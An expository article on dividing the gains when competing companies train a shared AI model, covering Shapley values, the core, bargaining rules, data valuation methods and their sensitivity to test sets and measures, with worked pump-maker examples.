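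Setting a payment requires information that competitors normally keep secret. In the taxi example, the larger company needs at least 1,500 euros and the smaller one can afford at most 13,700. To calculate these limits, the companies must know each other's costs, the cost they would have after pooling, and how readily customers switch between them (γ). The larger company would lose about 2,700 euros if γ were 0.95 instead of 0.8, and nothing if it were 0.6. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate how closely the two compete, and the smaller company has a reason to understate its gain.

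Huang and colleagues assume that contracts or regulation make each company's data contribution known to the other. Nguyen and colleagues assume that a trustworthy central server calculates and collects the payments. Neither assumption reveals the companies' costs or customer losses.

### Evidence from real companies

All these results about competition come from theory and simulation. None of the four theoretical models was tested on the profits of real competitors before and after they trained an AI model together. The Management Science paper cites a large experiment in which a company that suggests search terms got about 5% more clicks once it had another company's search data. This supports the assumption that one company's data can improve another's product, but not the prediction that the recipient then competes less hard.

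MELLODDY shows that ten competing drug makers can agree to train a model together. Tsoy and Konstantinov's model may explain this, since the companies pursue different diseases and the predictions are hard to learn. But the companies may also have joined because the EU paid part of the costs, or because each company kept the part of the model that predicted its own tests. A proper test of these explanations would need to include companies that considered joint training and turned it down.

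## Rules for dividing the gains

Once the partners have agreed on what every coalition could earn, they need a rule that turns those numbers into payments. In the pump example, A, B and C could earn 12 million euros a year together. A and B could earn 9 million, A and C 6 million, and B and C 3 million. Alone, A could earn 4 million, B 2 million and C nothing.

### Equal shares, data volume and cost

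The simplest rule pays each company the same amount, 4 million, and requires no measurement. But A and B would then receive 8 million between them, and they could earn 9 million without C, so they would do better to leave. Cong, Luo and colleagues (2021) add in their survey, *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines*, that equal shares are unfair to companies with more valuable data and may discourage them from cooperating again.

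Partners can instead pay in proportion to data volume, on the idea that every record deserves the same payment. If A holds 60% of the records, B 10% and C 30%, the payments are 7.2, 1.2 and 3.6 million. B gets less than the 2 million it could earn alone, even though adding its records to A's and C's doubles the group's revenue. C gets three times as much as B for records that cannot support a model on their own.

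Paying by cost means reimbursing each company for what it spent on its data, usually with a markup. This protects partners from losing money by taking part. Cong and colleagues object that cost-based prices don't reflect demand. A company whose expensive tests only duplicated A's readings would receive more than one whose repair shop collected rare breakdown records at almost no cost.

Cost matters more when the partners have yet to collect the data. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (2024) considers partners who divide that work among themselves. The cheapest plan can leave most or all of the collecting to the partners with the lowest costs, which is unfair to them. A bargaining rule can spread the work more fairly but raises the total cost. Cong and colleagues also describe a federated learning scheme that, in each round, pays more to companies that contributed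 more, while trying to keep the partners' unrecovered costs similar.

### What the group would lose

Another rule pays each company its marginal contribution as the last to join, which is the amount the group would lose if the company withdrew. Without A, revenue would fall from 12 million to 3 million, so A's last-in contribution is 9 million. B's is 6 million and C's is 3 million. Brandenburger and Nalebuff call this amount a company's added value.

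The contributions of A, B and C add up to 18 million, but the group has only 12 million to pay out, because each company claims gains that also depend on the other two. The partners could scale the payments down by a third, to 6, 4 and 2 million, but scaling fails when data overlap. If two companies hold identical records, the group loses nothing when either one withdraws, so both contributions are zero, however valuable the records are. Cong and colleagues also note this weakness.

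### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging the value a company adds when it joins over every order in which the partners could join. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Three companies can join in six orders. Each row below shows one order and what each company adds, in millions of euros.

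| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 6.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

In the fourth row, B starts with 2 million, C raises the total to 3 million and A raises it to 12 million. Every row adds up to 12 million, so the averages do too.

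In general, with *n* companies and a value function *v*, company *i* receives

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] · ( *v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S) ).

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not include *i*, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of companies in S. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. For A, this gives ⅓ × 4 + ⅙ × 7 + ⅙ × 6 + ⅓ × 9 = 6.5. Ten companies can form 1,023 coalitions, so estimating the values for real models requires shortcuts.

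Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The payments add up to everything the group earns (efficiency).
- Two companies that add the same to every coalition receive the same (symmetry).
- A company that adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing (the null-player condition).
- A company's payment for two tasks together equals the sum of its payments for each (additivity).

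If A, B and C also sold a model for compressors, additivity would mean that each gets the same total whether they divide the two revenues separately or together.

### An equal split of the surplus

The partners can also pay each company its standalone value and divide the rest equally:

*x_i* = *v*(*i*) + (1/*n*) · ( *v*(all) − the sum of all standalone values ).

The pump makers' surplus is 6 million, so each gets 2 million on top of its standalone value. A receives 6 million, B 4 million and C 2 million. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) traces this rule to a 1991 paper by Driessen and Funaki. The rationale is that no company can create the surplus without the others, so all have an equal claim to it.

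Nash bargaining, the compromise rule from the taxi example, leads to the same division here. According to *Bargaining Solutions* (2026), a set of lecture notes, the parties choose the outcome with the largest product of gains over what each would get if the talks failed. For the pump makers that product is

(*x_A* − 4) · (*x_B* − 2) · (*x_C* − 0).

*Quantifying Inefficiency of Fair Cost-Sharing Mechanisms for Sharing Economy* (2015) proves that, for a group of any size, the product of the members' gains is largest when the gains are equal, provided that members can pay each other without restriction. For example, gains of 2, 2 and 2 million give a product of 8, while gains of 3, 2 and 1 million give 6.

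With only two companies, the Shapley value also splits the surplus equally, as *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) points out. If only A and B took part, they would get 5.5 and 3.5 million under either rule. With three or more companies, the rules can differ because the equal-surplus split ignores what pairs could earn. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) compares the equal-surplus split with mixtures of the Shapley value and equal shares. The closest mixture contains 20% equal shares for three companies and 53% for five, and this percentage approaches 100% as the group grows. The pump makers' split of 6, 4 and 2 million is exactly the 20% mixture.

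### Divisions that no coalition would reject

A division lies in the core if no coalition could earn more by leaving than its members receive together. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881. For the pump makers, a division in the core must give A at least 4 million, B at least 2 million, A and B together at least 9 million, and so on for every row of the revenue table.

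The total is 12 million, so A and B can get their 9 million only if C gets at most 3 million. The same reasoning limits B to 6 million and A to 9 million. Each limit equals the company's last-in contribution, or added value, so no division in the core gives a company more than that.

| Rule | A | B | C | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | No, A and B get 8 and could earn 9 |
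| Data volume | 7.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 | No, B could earn 2 alone |
| Last-in contribution | 9 | 6 | 3 | No, the payments exceed 12 |
| Shapley value | 6.5 | 4 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Equal split of the surplus | 6 | 4 | 2 | Yes |

The core usually contains many divisions. Giving A 9 million, B 3 million and C nothing also qualifies, although C's data help every coalition they join. *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (Yan and Procaccia, 2021) suggests choosing the most equal division in the core. A and B would then get 4.5 million each and C 3 million, so B would receive as much as A despite adding less to every coalition.

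### When the Shapley value falls outside the core

The Shapley division lies in the core in the pump example because the example is convex, meaning that a company adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. For example, C adds 2 million to A alone and 3 million to A and B together. *The Shapley Value and the Core*, a set of lecture slides, says that convex cases are not too rare in practice. But Yan and Procaccia point out that training data typically have diminishing returns, as in the learning curve, in which case the Shapley division isn't guaranteed to lie in the core.

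Suppose A holds sensor readings, while B and C hold copies of the same repair log. A model that needs both kinds of data earns 12 million. A's Shapley value is 8 million, and B and C get 2 million each. A and B could leave together and keep 12 million instead of 10 million, so this division is not in the core. The only division in the core gives A everything, because A can replace either B or C with the other. This may be a good prediction of what A could extract, but it pays nothing for the log, even though the model needs it. The Shapley value at least pays 4 million for the log, split between B and C, and would pay 6 million if only one company held it.

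Sometimes the core is empty, as in Serrano's example of a vote among three players in which any two form a majority. The same would be true if any two of three pump makers had enough data to earn the full 12 million. However they divided the money, some pair could earn more by leaving out the third company. Equal shares of 4 million would give A and B 8 million together, so they could drop C and take 6 million each. C could then offer A 7 million to drop B, and so on. In such cases Yan and Procaccia recommend the least core, which makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible. Here it gives each company 4 million, which leaves every pair 4 million short of what it could earn.

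Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated Yan and Procaccia's experiments, in which the players were single data points or input variables, and concluded that estimates of the least core depend heavily on the learning problem, which makes the method difficult to apply. This conclusion is about estimation and does not affect Yan and Procaccia's argument that payments should give no group of suppliers a reason to leave.

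The Shapley value does have a weaker guarantee. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) proves that it gives each company at least its standalone value, as long as separate groups never earn less by merging. The taxi companies with identical services don't meet that condition, because pooling their data lowered their combined profit.

### Cost, need and bargaining power

The Shapley value depends only on what companies add to coalitions. If B spends 1 million a year on collecting its records, its payment is still 4 million, which leaves it 3 million. Subtracting the cost from the value of every coalition that includes B lowers B's Shapley value by exactly 1 million, so B still bears the whole cost.

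Partners who want to help weaker members can mix the Shapley value with equal shares. A half-and-half mixture gives the pump makers 5.25, 4 and 2.75 million. The mixture stays in the core as long as the Shapley value has a weight of at least 40%. The economists Nowak and Radzik proposed the solidarity value, which gives a newcomer the average of all members' marginal contributions to the enlarged group rather than its own contribution. The pump makers would get 5, 4 and 3 million, which is just inside the core.

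Another reply to the objection about bargaining power comes from a negotiation that Hart and Mas-Colell devised in 1996, which Serrano describes. In its simplest form, a lottery picks one company to propose a division. If all the others accept, the companies carry it out. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with nothing and the rest start again.

If C is picked, it has to offer A 5.5 million and B 3.5 million, the amounts they would expect without it, and it keeps 3 million. If B is picked, it offers A 5 million and C 1 million, and keeps 6 million. If A is picked, it offers B 2.5 million and C half a million, and keeps 9 million. Averaged over the lottery, A expects 6.5 million, B 4 million and C 1.5 million, which are their Shapley values. Self-interested bargaining can therefore produce the Shapley division, but only if every company has the same chance to propose. If A always made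 the first offer, it would keep 9 million.

### Is additivity necessary?

Additivity is the hardest of Shapley's conditions to defend as a matter of fairness. Serrano considers it mainly a mathematical convenience. Researchers who study how to value data often justify it by treating each test case as a separate task, so that a company's scores on the cases add up to its score on the whole test. Yan and Procaccia reply that one can measure accuracy on the whole test from the start. Their preferred division meets the other three conditions but not additivity.

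The standard defence of the Shapley value is a theorem that Young published in 1985. Young replaced additivity and the null-player condition with the requirement that a company's payment depend only on its own marginal contributions. The Shapley value is again the only rule that meets this requirement along with efficiency and symmetry. Partners can still disagree about whether payments should depend only on marginal contributions. A partner who thinks standalone values deserve special weight, as in the equal-surplus split, will reject Young's condition too.

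*Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) describes an experiment in which 75 people divided 60 pieces of gold among three imaginary players of a video game. In every round, at least 25 of them chose equal shares. In one round, the players could earn 40, 10 and 10 pieces alone, and any two could earn 60 together. The Shapley division was 30, 15 and 15, but 14 people chose roughly the equal-surplus split of 40, 10 and 10. People's choices also broke the null-player and additivity conditions.

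An earlier experiment by de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, gave results closer to the Shapley value, and a mixture of equal shares and the Shapley value described them well. But no player there could earn anything alone, so standalone values could not influence anyone. Both studies asked impartial outsiders. Yan and Procaccia cite research on markets, where the core predicted payments better than the Shapley value did. Companies negotiating over their own money are probably closer to markets, but none of these experiments involved companies or AI models.

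### Who chooses the value function

Partners who agree to use the Shapley value can still disagree about every payment, because the result depends on how they value each coalition. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) shows this for news publishers whose reporting appears in AI-generated answers. Suppose three outlets carry the same fact and one of them published it first. If a coalition gets credit for any fact that its members carry, the Shapley value pays each outlet a third. If it gets credit only for facts that its members published first, the first outlet receives everything. If a coalition is worth something only when it can supply every fact in the answer, most of the money goes to outlets that no others can replace.

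Mobius and colleagues applied these rules to 1,974 answers about the conflict between Iran and the United States. Established newsrooms received 42% of the money when the rules counted all carriers and 46% to 50% when they counted only the first.

Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, measure contributions as ratios instead of differences. When B joins A and revenue rises from 4 million to 9 million, B's contribution is 125% instead of 5 million. Joining a coalition worth nothing counts as zero, since there is nothing to divide by. Filter and colleagues use the averages of these ratios to decide how good a model each company receives. If the pump makers divided their 12 million in the same proportions, A would get about 7.9 million, B 2.7 million and C 1.4 million, so A would prefer this method to one based on differences, while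 B would not.

The partners must also agree on what to measure, such as revenue from outside customers or accuracy on a shared test. Cong and colleagues expect agreement to be hardest for general-purpose models such as language models, because people judge them on many different tasks.

Dividing the gains is also harder because a model can be copied. In an example from *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning*, an undergraduate dissertation (Chen 2020), two companies have data worth 1 each separately and 2 together. The Shapley value gives each company 1, the same as it had alone, although both could use a copy of the model worth 2. Revenue from waterworks is a fixed sum that the pump makers have to divide, but their savings from using the model in their own factories are not. The companies can also reward each other with models.

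A company can sometimes raise its payment by registering as several participants. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proves that no payment scheme can prevent this while paying every registered participant exactly its Shapley value.

### What counts as an outside option

The core and the equal-surplus split both depend on what companies could earn elsewhere. The standard theory assumes, as Serrano points out, that outsiders cannot reduce what a coalition earns, but competitors can. If A left, B and C might sell a rival model to the same waterworks and cut A's revenue from 4 million to 3 million. The equal-surplus split would then give A about 5.3 million instead of 6 million, and B and C about 0.3 million more each.

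The split also depends on how the companies negotiate. If A and B already work together, C negotiates with a pair that can earn 9 million without it. Splitting the remaining 3 million equally between C and the pair gives C 1.5 million instead of 2 million. A and B then divide their 10.5 million by the same rule, so A gets 6.25 million and B gets 4.25 million.

A free public model can raise a company's standalone value, as OpenFold3 does for drug makers with their own structures. A company can also lose bargaining power once the model is trained. Before training, B's withdrawal would cost the others 6 million a year. After training, if A and C may keep selling the model without B, its withdrawal costs them nothing until they need fresh data.

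## Measuring what each company's data contributed

The Shapley value and the core both require a value for every coalition. The partners get these values by training a model on each coalition's combined data and testing it. Ten companies would need 1,023 models, one for every coalition of at least one company. The five drug companies that trained a protein model together ran their processors for nearly a month. Training a model for each of their 31 possible coalitions could have taken up to two and a half years on the same machines.

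Most research on this problem values single training records, often to find bad ones or to pick a smaller training set. With 100 records, there are about 10^30 possible coalitions. Dividing gains among ten companies takes far less computation, because each company counts as one participant however many records it holds. But most tests of the scores' reliability also used single records, and scores for whole companies may behave differently.

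### Sampling the joining orders

The usual shortcut is to try only some of the orders in which the companies could have joined. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random order of the companies.
2. Train a model on the first company's data and test it.
3. Add the next company's data, train again, and credit that company with the change in the test score.
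4. Continue until every company has joined.
5. Draw another order and repeat, then average each company's credits.

Suppose the pump makers drew only two orders, A, B, C and C, A, B. A would add 4 million euros in the first and 6 million in the second, B would add 5 and 6 million, and C would add 3 million and nothing. The averages are 5 million for A, 5.5 million for B and 1.5 million for C, so B would get 0.5 million more than A. The exact Shapley values are 4 million for A and 6.5 million for B, a difference of 2.5 million. Drawing more orders reduces the error slowly, and the typical error in A's payment would be about 410,000 euros with 25 orders and 210,000 with 100.

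With ten companies, each order needs ten models, but the last is always the same because it is trained on everyone's data. Twenty orders therefore need at most 181 models instead of 1,023. For single records, even one order takes too much computation. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the common remedy of stopping partway through an order once new records barely change the score and counting the remaining records as adding nothing.

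### Scoring contributions during training

Other methods train the model only once. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) assigns credit at each of the many small steps that make up training. Every record in the current batch pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the parameters move by the sum of these pushes. A record deserves credit if its push lowers the error on the test data.

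In the simplest version, a record's credit at one step is

η · (**g**_test · **g**_record).

η is the step size, and each **g** is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error changes with each parameter. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, η is 0.1 and the test gradient is (2, 1). A record with gradient (3, 0) gets a credit of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, meaning it lowers the test error by about 0.6. A record with gradient (−1, 1) gets −0.1, meaning it raises the test error by about 0.1. A company's score is the sum of its records' credits over all steps.

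The formula assumes that the error changes in a straight line over each small step. On GPT-2, an early language model, its estimates of the change in error were off by less than 10%, and those of a more detailed version were off by less than 4%. With enough memory, the simple version takes hardly longer than ordinary training. Wang and colleagues also found that general text contributed most early in training, while text close to the final task contributed most later.

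The method needs the test data before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. Partners who change the test set afterwards have to train again.

In federated learning, the coordinator can apply the same idea to whole companies, since it already receives every company's new parameters in each round. For every coalition of companies, it can average the members' parameters and test the resulting model, then use the test results to calculate each company's Shapley value for that round. A company's total score is the sum of its values over all rounds. With ten companies, this takes 1,024 tests per round but no extra training.

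The two companies with 3,000 and 1,000 examples trained one parameter to 2.0 and 4.0, respectively. Suppose the round started from 1.0, the best value is 3.0, and the error is the squared distance from the best value. The error is then 4 at the start, 1 with either company's value alone, and 0.25 with the weighted average of 2.5. Whichever company joins first reduces the error by 3, and the other reduces it by 0.75. Each company's score is the average of these two reductions, 1.875, although one company has three times as much data.

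Scoring by rounds requires the coordinator to see each company's update, which the encryption in MELLODDY prevented. Both single-run methods also credit a company for improving a model that the others have already helped to train. They do not measure how good a model companies B and C could have trained without A, so the partners cannot use the scores to check whether a division lies in the core.

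| Method, for ten companies | Models to train | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1,023 | Nothing |
| Sampling 20 joining orders | At most 181 | The orders not drawn |
| Last-in contribution | 11 | What a company adds to smaller groups |
| Scoring each federated round | 1 | What a coalition could train by itself |
| Scoring each training step | 1 | The same, and the curve of the error within a step |

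### The choice of test data

The partners also have to choose which data to test the models on. Suppose two companies divide 10 million euros according to how much each company's data improve a model's accuracy. On pumps that run cold, the first company's data add 30 percentage points and the second's add 10. On pumps that run hot, the figures are reversed. If half of the test cases are cold pumps, each company gets 5 million. If 80% are cold pumps, the average contributions are 26 and 14 points, so the first company gets 6.5 million and the second 3.5 million, even though the model and the companies' data are the same.

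Even small changes to the test cases can affect the values assigned to training records. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the test data, as a company might do to protect its customers' privacy. They used nearest-neighbour models, which here classified each case by its five most similar training records. On an artificial data set and six real ones, including records of credit card defaults, the training records' values shrank towards zero and fewer were positive.

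The noise moves a test case slightly, so different training records become its closest neighbours and receive the credit. For test cases near the border between two classes, credits and debits start to cancel out. For other cases, the noise mostly turns small positive values negative.

If the partners divide a fixed sum in proportion to the scores, each company's payment stays the same when all the scores shrink by the same proportion. If the scores shrink by different proportions, some companies lose money. If the contract instead pays a fixed price per point, every company whose score shrinks loses money. The experiments covered single records and one type of model, so they don't show how much a company's share would change.

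Shen and colleagues propose rescaling the scores of border cases and other cases separately, so that each group's scores are as spread out as they were before the noise, and then shifting all scores until the same share of them is positive as before. The corrected scores match the originals much better on these two properties, but the correction was designed to match them. It also requires the original scores, and partners who had those would not need a correction.

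### The choice of measure

Partners who agree on the test data can still disagree about how to score a model on them. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) took 100 training records and 50 test records from each of several public data sets. They ranked the training records by value under two common measures, accuracy and the F1-score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

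| Data set | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |

On the Credit data, a correlation of −0.47 means that accuracy and F1-score rank the records in opposite order in nearly three quarters of all pairs. A contract that paid by accuracy would reward mostly different records from one that paid by F1-score.

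The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every coalition equal weight, while the Shapley value gives more weight to very small and very large ones. The Banzhaf ranking was usually more stable than the Shapley ranking, though not on the Pol dataset. However, payments based on Banzhaf values need not add up to the total being divided. In the earlier example, where A holds sensor readings and B and C hold copies of the same repair log, the Banzhaf values are 9, 3 and 3 million, but the model earns only 12 million. Scaling them down to that total gives 7.2, 2.4 and 2.4 million, compared with 8, 2 and 2 million under the Shapley value.

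The partners must also decide what a model trained on very little data is worth. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that this choice has no effect on the final model but can greatly change how credit is divided. One option is to treat any coalition below a certain size as if it had no model. In an experiment with credit data, they varied this threshold from zero to 10% of the records. A typical record's payment could differ between its best and worst thresholds by about five times the average payment, and some payments differed by up to 15 times the average.

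The pump makers could have the same dispute. If they decide that a model trained on one company's data is too unreliable to count, the standalone values of A and B drop from 4 and 2 million euros to zero. A's Shapley value then falls from 6.5 to 5.5 million, C's rises from 1.5 to 2.5 million, and B's stays at 4 million. The three together still earn 12 million.

Diehl and Wilson also varied how heavily a false alarm counted relative to a missed case. For models that predict a number, they compared scoring by the average squared error with scoring by its square root. In every data set, some records' values hardly changed, but most changed considerably. They also tested random groups containing 10% of the records, and found that members' gains and losses did not simply cancel out, so a biased evaluator could favour a whole group. A group of records is closer to a company's contribution than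 a single record is, but these groups were random samples, not data from different sources.

The last-in contribution avoids the problem of small coalitions because it compares the full model only with models trained without one company's data. But it still depends on the test data and the performance measure, and it gives no credit for data that another company also supplies.

### Samples and large groups

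A company may share only a sample of its records, for example because of privacy rules, and a different sample would have given a different score. Jia and Pei treat this score, the Shapley value, as a random quantity and estimate its average and variance across samples.

In a small worked example, three providers score 2.5, 2.0 and 4.5 with one set of samples, and 2.0, 3.5 and 2.5 with another. The third provider's share falls from 50% to 31%. Its average score is 3.5, but with only two sets of samples the typical error in that average is 1.0, so its lead over the lowest provider, which averages 2.25, could easily be due to chance.

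One test used data on 4,898 white wines, divided by alcohol content among ten imaginary providers. A model predicted each wine's quality score. With 100 joining orders per set of samples, increasing the number of sets from 10 to 200 cut the variance of the estimated average by 94%. But each provider must hand over new records for every set, which may defeat the purpose of sharing only a sample.

Jia and Pei let each provider supply one pool of records and drew repeated samples from it. With a limit of about 2,500 records in total, drawing new records for each round of scoring allowed only four rounds. Reusing the pools allowed 50 rounds and cut the variance by 81% to 91%. The advantage disappeared or nearly disappeared when providers could supply 30,000 records. Reusing a pool gives no information about the records a provider kept back, so the estimated uncertainty may be too low if the pool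 is small.

In tests with up to 1,000 providers, accuracy did not worsen as the group grew. But each provider's contribution in these tests was independent of the others', so the tests did not include overlapping data.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, calculated how the value of one provider's data changes as others join. They kept that provider's data fixed and drew the other providers at random from a common population. In a large group, the provider's Shapley value is approximately

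(*n_i* / *n̄*) · *c_i* · *H* / *I*.

Here *n_i* is the provider's number of records, *n̄* is the average number per provider and *I* is the number of providers. *H* is the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(*I* − 1). The factor *c_i* measures how far the provider's data differ from the average mix in a way that affects the model's score. It is negative if the difference makes the model worse.

*H*/*I* is about 0.28 for 10 providers, 0.052 for 100 and 0.0075 for 1,000. The same data set loses about four fifths of its value when the group grows from 10 to 100, or more if *c_i* is zero. An error that is small relative to a provider's payment in a group of 10 can exceed the whole payment in a group of 1,000. To keep the error small relative to the payment, the number of sampled joining orders has to grow faster than (*I* / log *I*)², which is about 19 for 10 providers, 470 for 100 and 21,000 for 1,000. In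 simulations with 50 to 3,500 artificial providers, sampling did better than this worst-case calculation.

The formula assumes that a model's value depends only on the mix of data, not the amount. But under the learning curve, more data of the same kind still improve the model. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how payments shrink in large groups than for calculating what ten companies should receive.

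### Language models

Training a language model for every coalition of companies usually takes too much compute. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists several substitutes that need less compute, such as valuing the data with a simple classifier or asking a language model to estimate the value.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, propose a price based on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. The price of a data source is

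*P* = *p* · *T* · (1 + β · *V*),

where *p* is a base price per token, *T* is the number of tokens, *V* is a quality score from 0 to 1 and β sets how much quality counts. If the base price is 10 euros per million tokens and β is 1, a source with 500 million tokens and a score of 0.5 costs 7,500 euros. The score combines four measures, including an estimate of the Shapley value from 64 joining orders and the loss in performance when the source is left out. The weights are 0.25 for text quality, 0.35 for the loss in performance, and 0.20 each for the Shapley value and an estimate based on gradients.

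Xu and colleagues tested the method on instructions, mathematics problems and computer code, with 12 training examples and four sources for each, using a simple classifier in place of the language model. They ranked the sources by how much worse the classifier did without each one, then compared each measure's ranking with this reference. Counting tokens gave a correlation of −0.01, the Shapley estimate −0.04 and the combined score 0.48. The leave-one-out measure reached 0.99, as expected, because the reference ranking came from the same kind of calculation on the same classifier. The test shows that counting tokens is a poor guide to what helped this classifier, but not that the prices would be right for a language model.

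The formula also keeps much of the old reliance on volume. If β is 1, a seller that duplicated all its text would be paid for twice as many tokens and would never receive less than before, even if its score fell from 1 to 0.

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) deals with a later stage, in which developers train an existing language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. The method trains one model for each data source instead of one for every combination of sources, so ten sources require 10 training runs instead of 1,023.

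Multiplying the changes in probability from training on each source separately gives an estimate for a model trained on all of them. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the original model picks the better one 10% of the time. Training on the first source raises this to 20%, and training on the second raises it to 15%. The first source doubles the better answer's probability and the second multiplies it by 1.5, so its new weight is 0.10 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.30. The same calculation for the worse answer gives about 0.76. Dividing 0.30 by the sum of the two weights gives the better answer an estimated probability of 28% after training on both sources.

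The shortcut is exact only if the model is trained on one source after another, with each run starting from the previous run's model and reaching the best possible result. Training on all the data at once can give a different model. The calculation also assumes that a copy of a source shifts the model as far again as the original did. Tamine and colleagues scored the combined models with several reward models (separate models that grade answers) and found that the sources' contributions varied with the reward model used.

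### Fixing the measurement in a contract

Whoever picks the test set and the measure influences every payment, even if the contract specifies the Shapley value. Diehl and Wilson suggest that contributors agree on these choices together, that evaluators keep a traceable record of how they calculated the scores, or that regulators set standards for each industry. They didn't test any of these proposals. An agreed test set prevents one party from changing the rules later, but it can still favour some partners, and those with the most technical staff will probably have the most say in designing it.

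Once a small group of, say, ten companies has trained the models for all coalitions, it can check how much the choice of test set or measure matters by scoring the same models again, without retraining. The companies could try this on old data and agree on the measure before anyone sees the real scores, because afterwards each would know which measure gave it the largest payment. Tamine, Vono and colleagues propose a single number for how stable a ranking is when the measure changes. It takes little extra computing, and on their public data sets it was low where the rankings under accuracy and F1-score disagreed. It covers only some measures for classification and does not show which measure to use.

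Partners can also attach a margin of error to each score. Jia and Pei's method provides the variance needed to calculate the margin, and their experiments show that it works for uncertainty due to sampling. The margin does not include uncertainty about the test set or the measure, which could be larger. Xu and colleagues calculate a range from the disagreement between three of their measures and convert it into a range of prices. A score between 0.2 and 0.8 would put the price of the 500-million-token source between 6,000 and 9,000 euros. They call the range a rule of thumb, not a true confidence interval.

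A payment band pays companies equally if their scores are too close to tell apart. In Jia and Pei's example, two sets of samples would not justify paying the third provider more than the first. Bands reduce arguments over small differences, but a company just below a higher band could gain a lot from a slightly higher score. No experiment covered here tested price ranges or bands on actual payments between companies.

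## Paying contributors in money or in better models

The pump makers can pay each other out of what the waterworks pay them. Many partners train a shared model for their own use and never sell it, so they have no such income. For them, *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed paying each company with its own version of the model, and giving better versions to companies whose data contributed more.

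Sim and colleagues give three reasons for not using money. Some partners, such as hospitals, mainly want better predictions. Often there is no money to hand out. For example, a government agency that sponsors a project may not be allowed to pay companies with tax money. And if partners had to pay to join, they would argue about the fee, and some with valuable data could not afford it. Models also don't have to be divided like money, since every partner can have a copy.

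### Valuing data without a test set

The previous section showed how much a payment can depend on the test data. Sim and colleagues avoid test data by measuring how much a coalition's records reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters:

*v*(S) = H(θ) − H(θ | data of S).

θ stands for the parameters, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is the information gain. Suppose a model has one parameter, the extra wear that a pump suffers per degree of heat, and that the uncertainty about it follows a bell curve. Each halving of the margin of error then adds one bit. If A's records halve the margin, they are worth one bit, and if A's and B's records together cut it to an eighth, they are worth three.

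This way, two hospitals don't have to agree on test patients when one cares most about predictions for women and the other about predictions for young patients. Sim and colleagues would still prefer to use accuracy on a common test set if the partners could agree on one.

### The reward formula

Sim and colleagues adapted the usual conditions from game theory to goods that people can copy:

- No company receives a better model than the one trained on all the data, and at least one company receives that model.
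- Every company receives a model at least as good as the one it could train alone.
- Companies whose data help every coalition equally receive equally good models, and a company whose data help nobody receives a worthless one.
- A company receives a better model than another if its data help some coalition more and none less. It also receives a better model than before if it improves its data.
- No group could leave and train a model that would be better for every one of its members. This condition is optional.

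They would also like the models to be worth as much as possible in total, which conflicts with fairness. Their formula lets the partners choose a compromise:

*r_i* = (φ_i / φ_max)^ρ · *v*(all).

Here *r_i* is the quality of company *i*'s model, φ_i is the company's Shapley value, φ_max is the largest Shapley value in the group and ρ is a number from 0 to 1. At ρ = 1, quality is proportional to the Shapley value. As ρ falls, the weaker models get closer to the best one, and at ρ = 0 every company gets the full model, even one that contributed nothing useful.

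Suppose that A, B and C use their model only in their own factories. The figures in the revenue table now measure model quality, and each point is worth a million euros a year to each company. The Shapley values are still 6.5, 4 and 1.5. At ρ = 1, A, B and C get models worth 12, 7.4 and 2.8 million euros a year, and at ρ = 0.5 they get models worth 12, 9.4 and 5.8 million.

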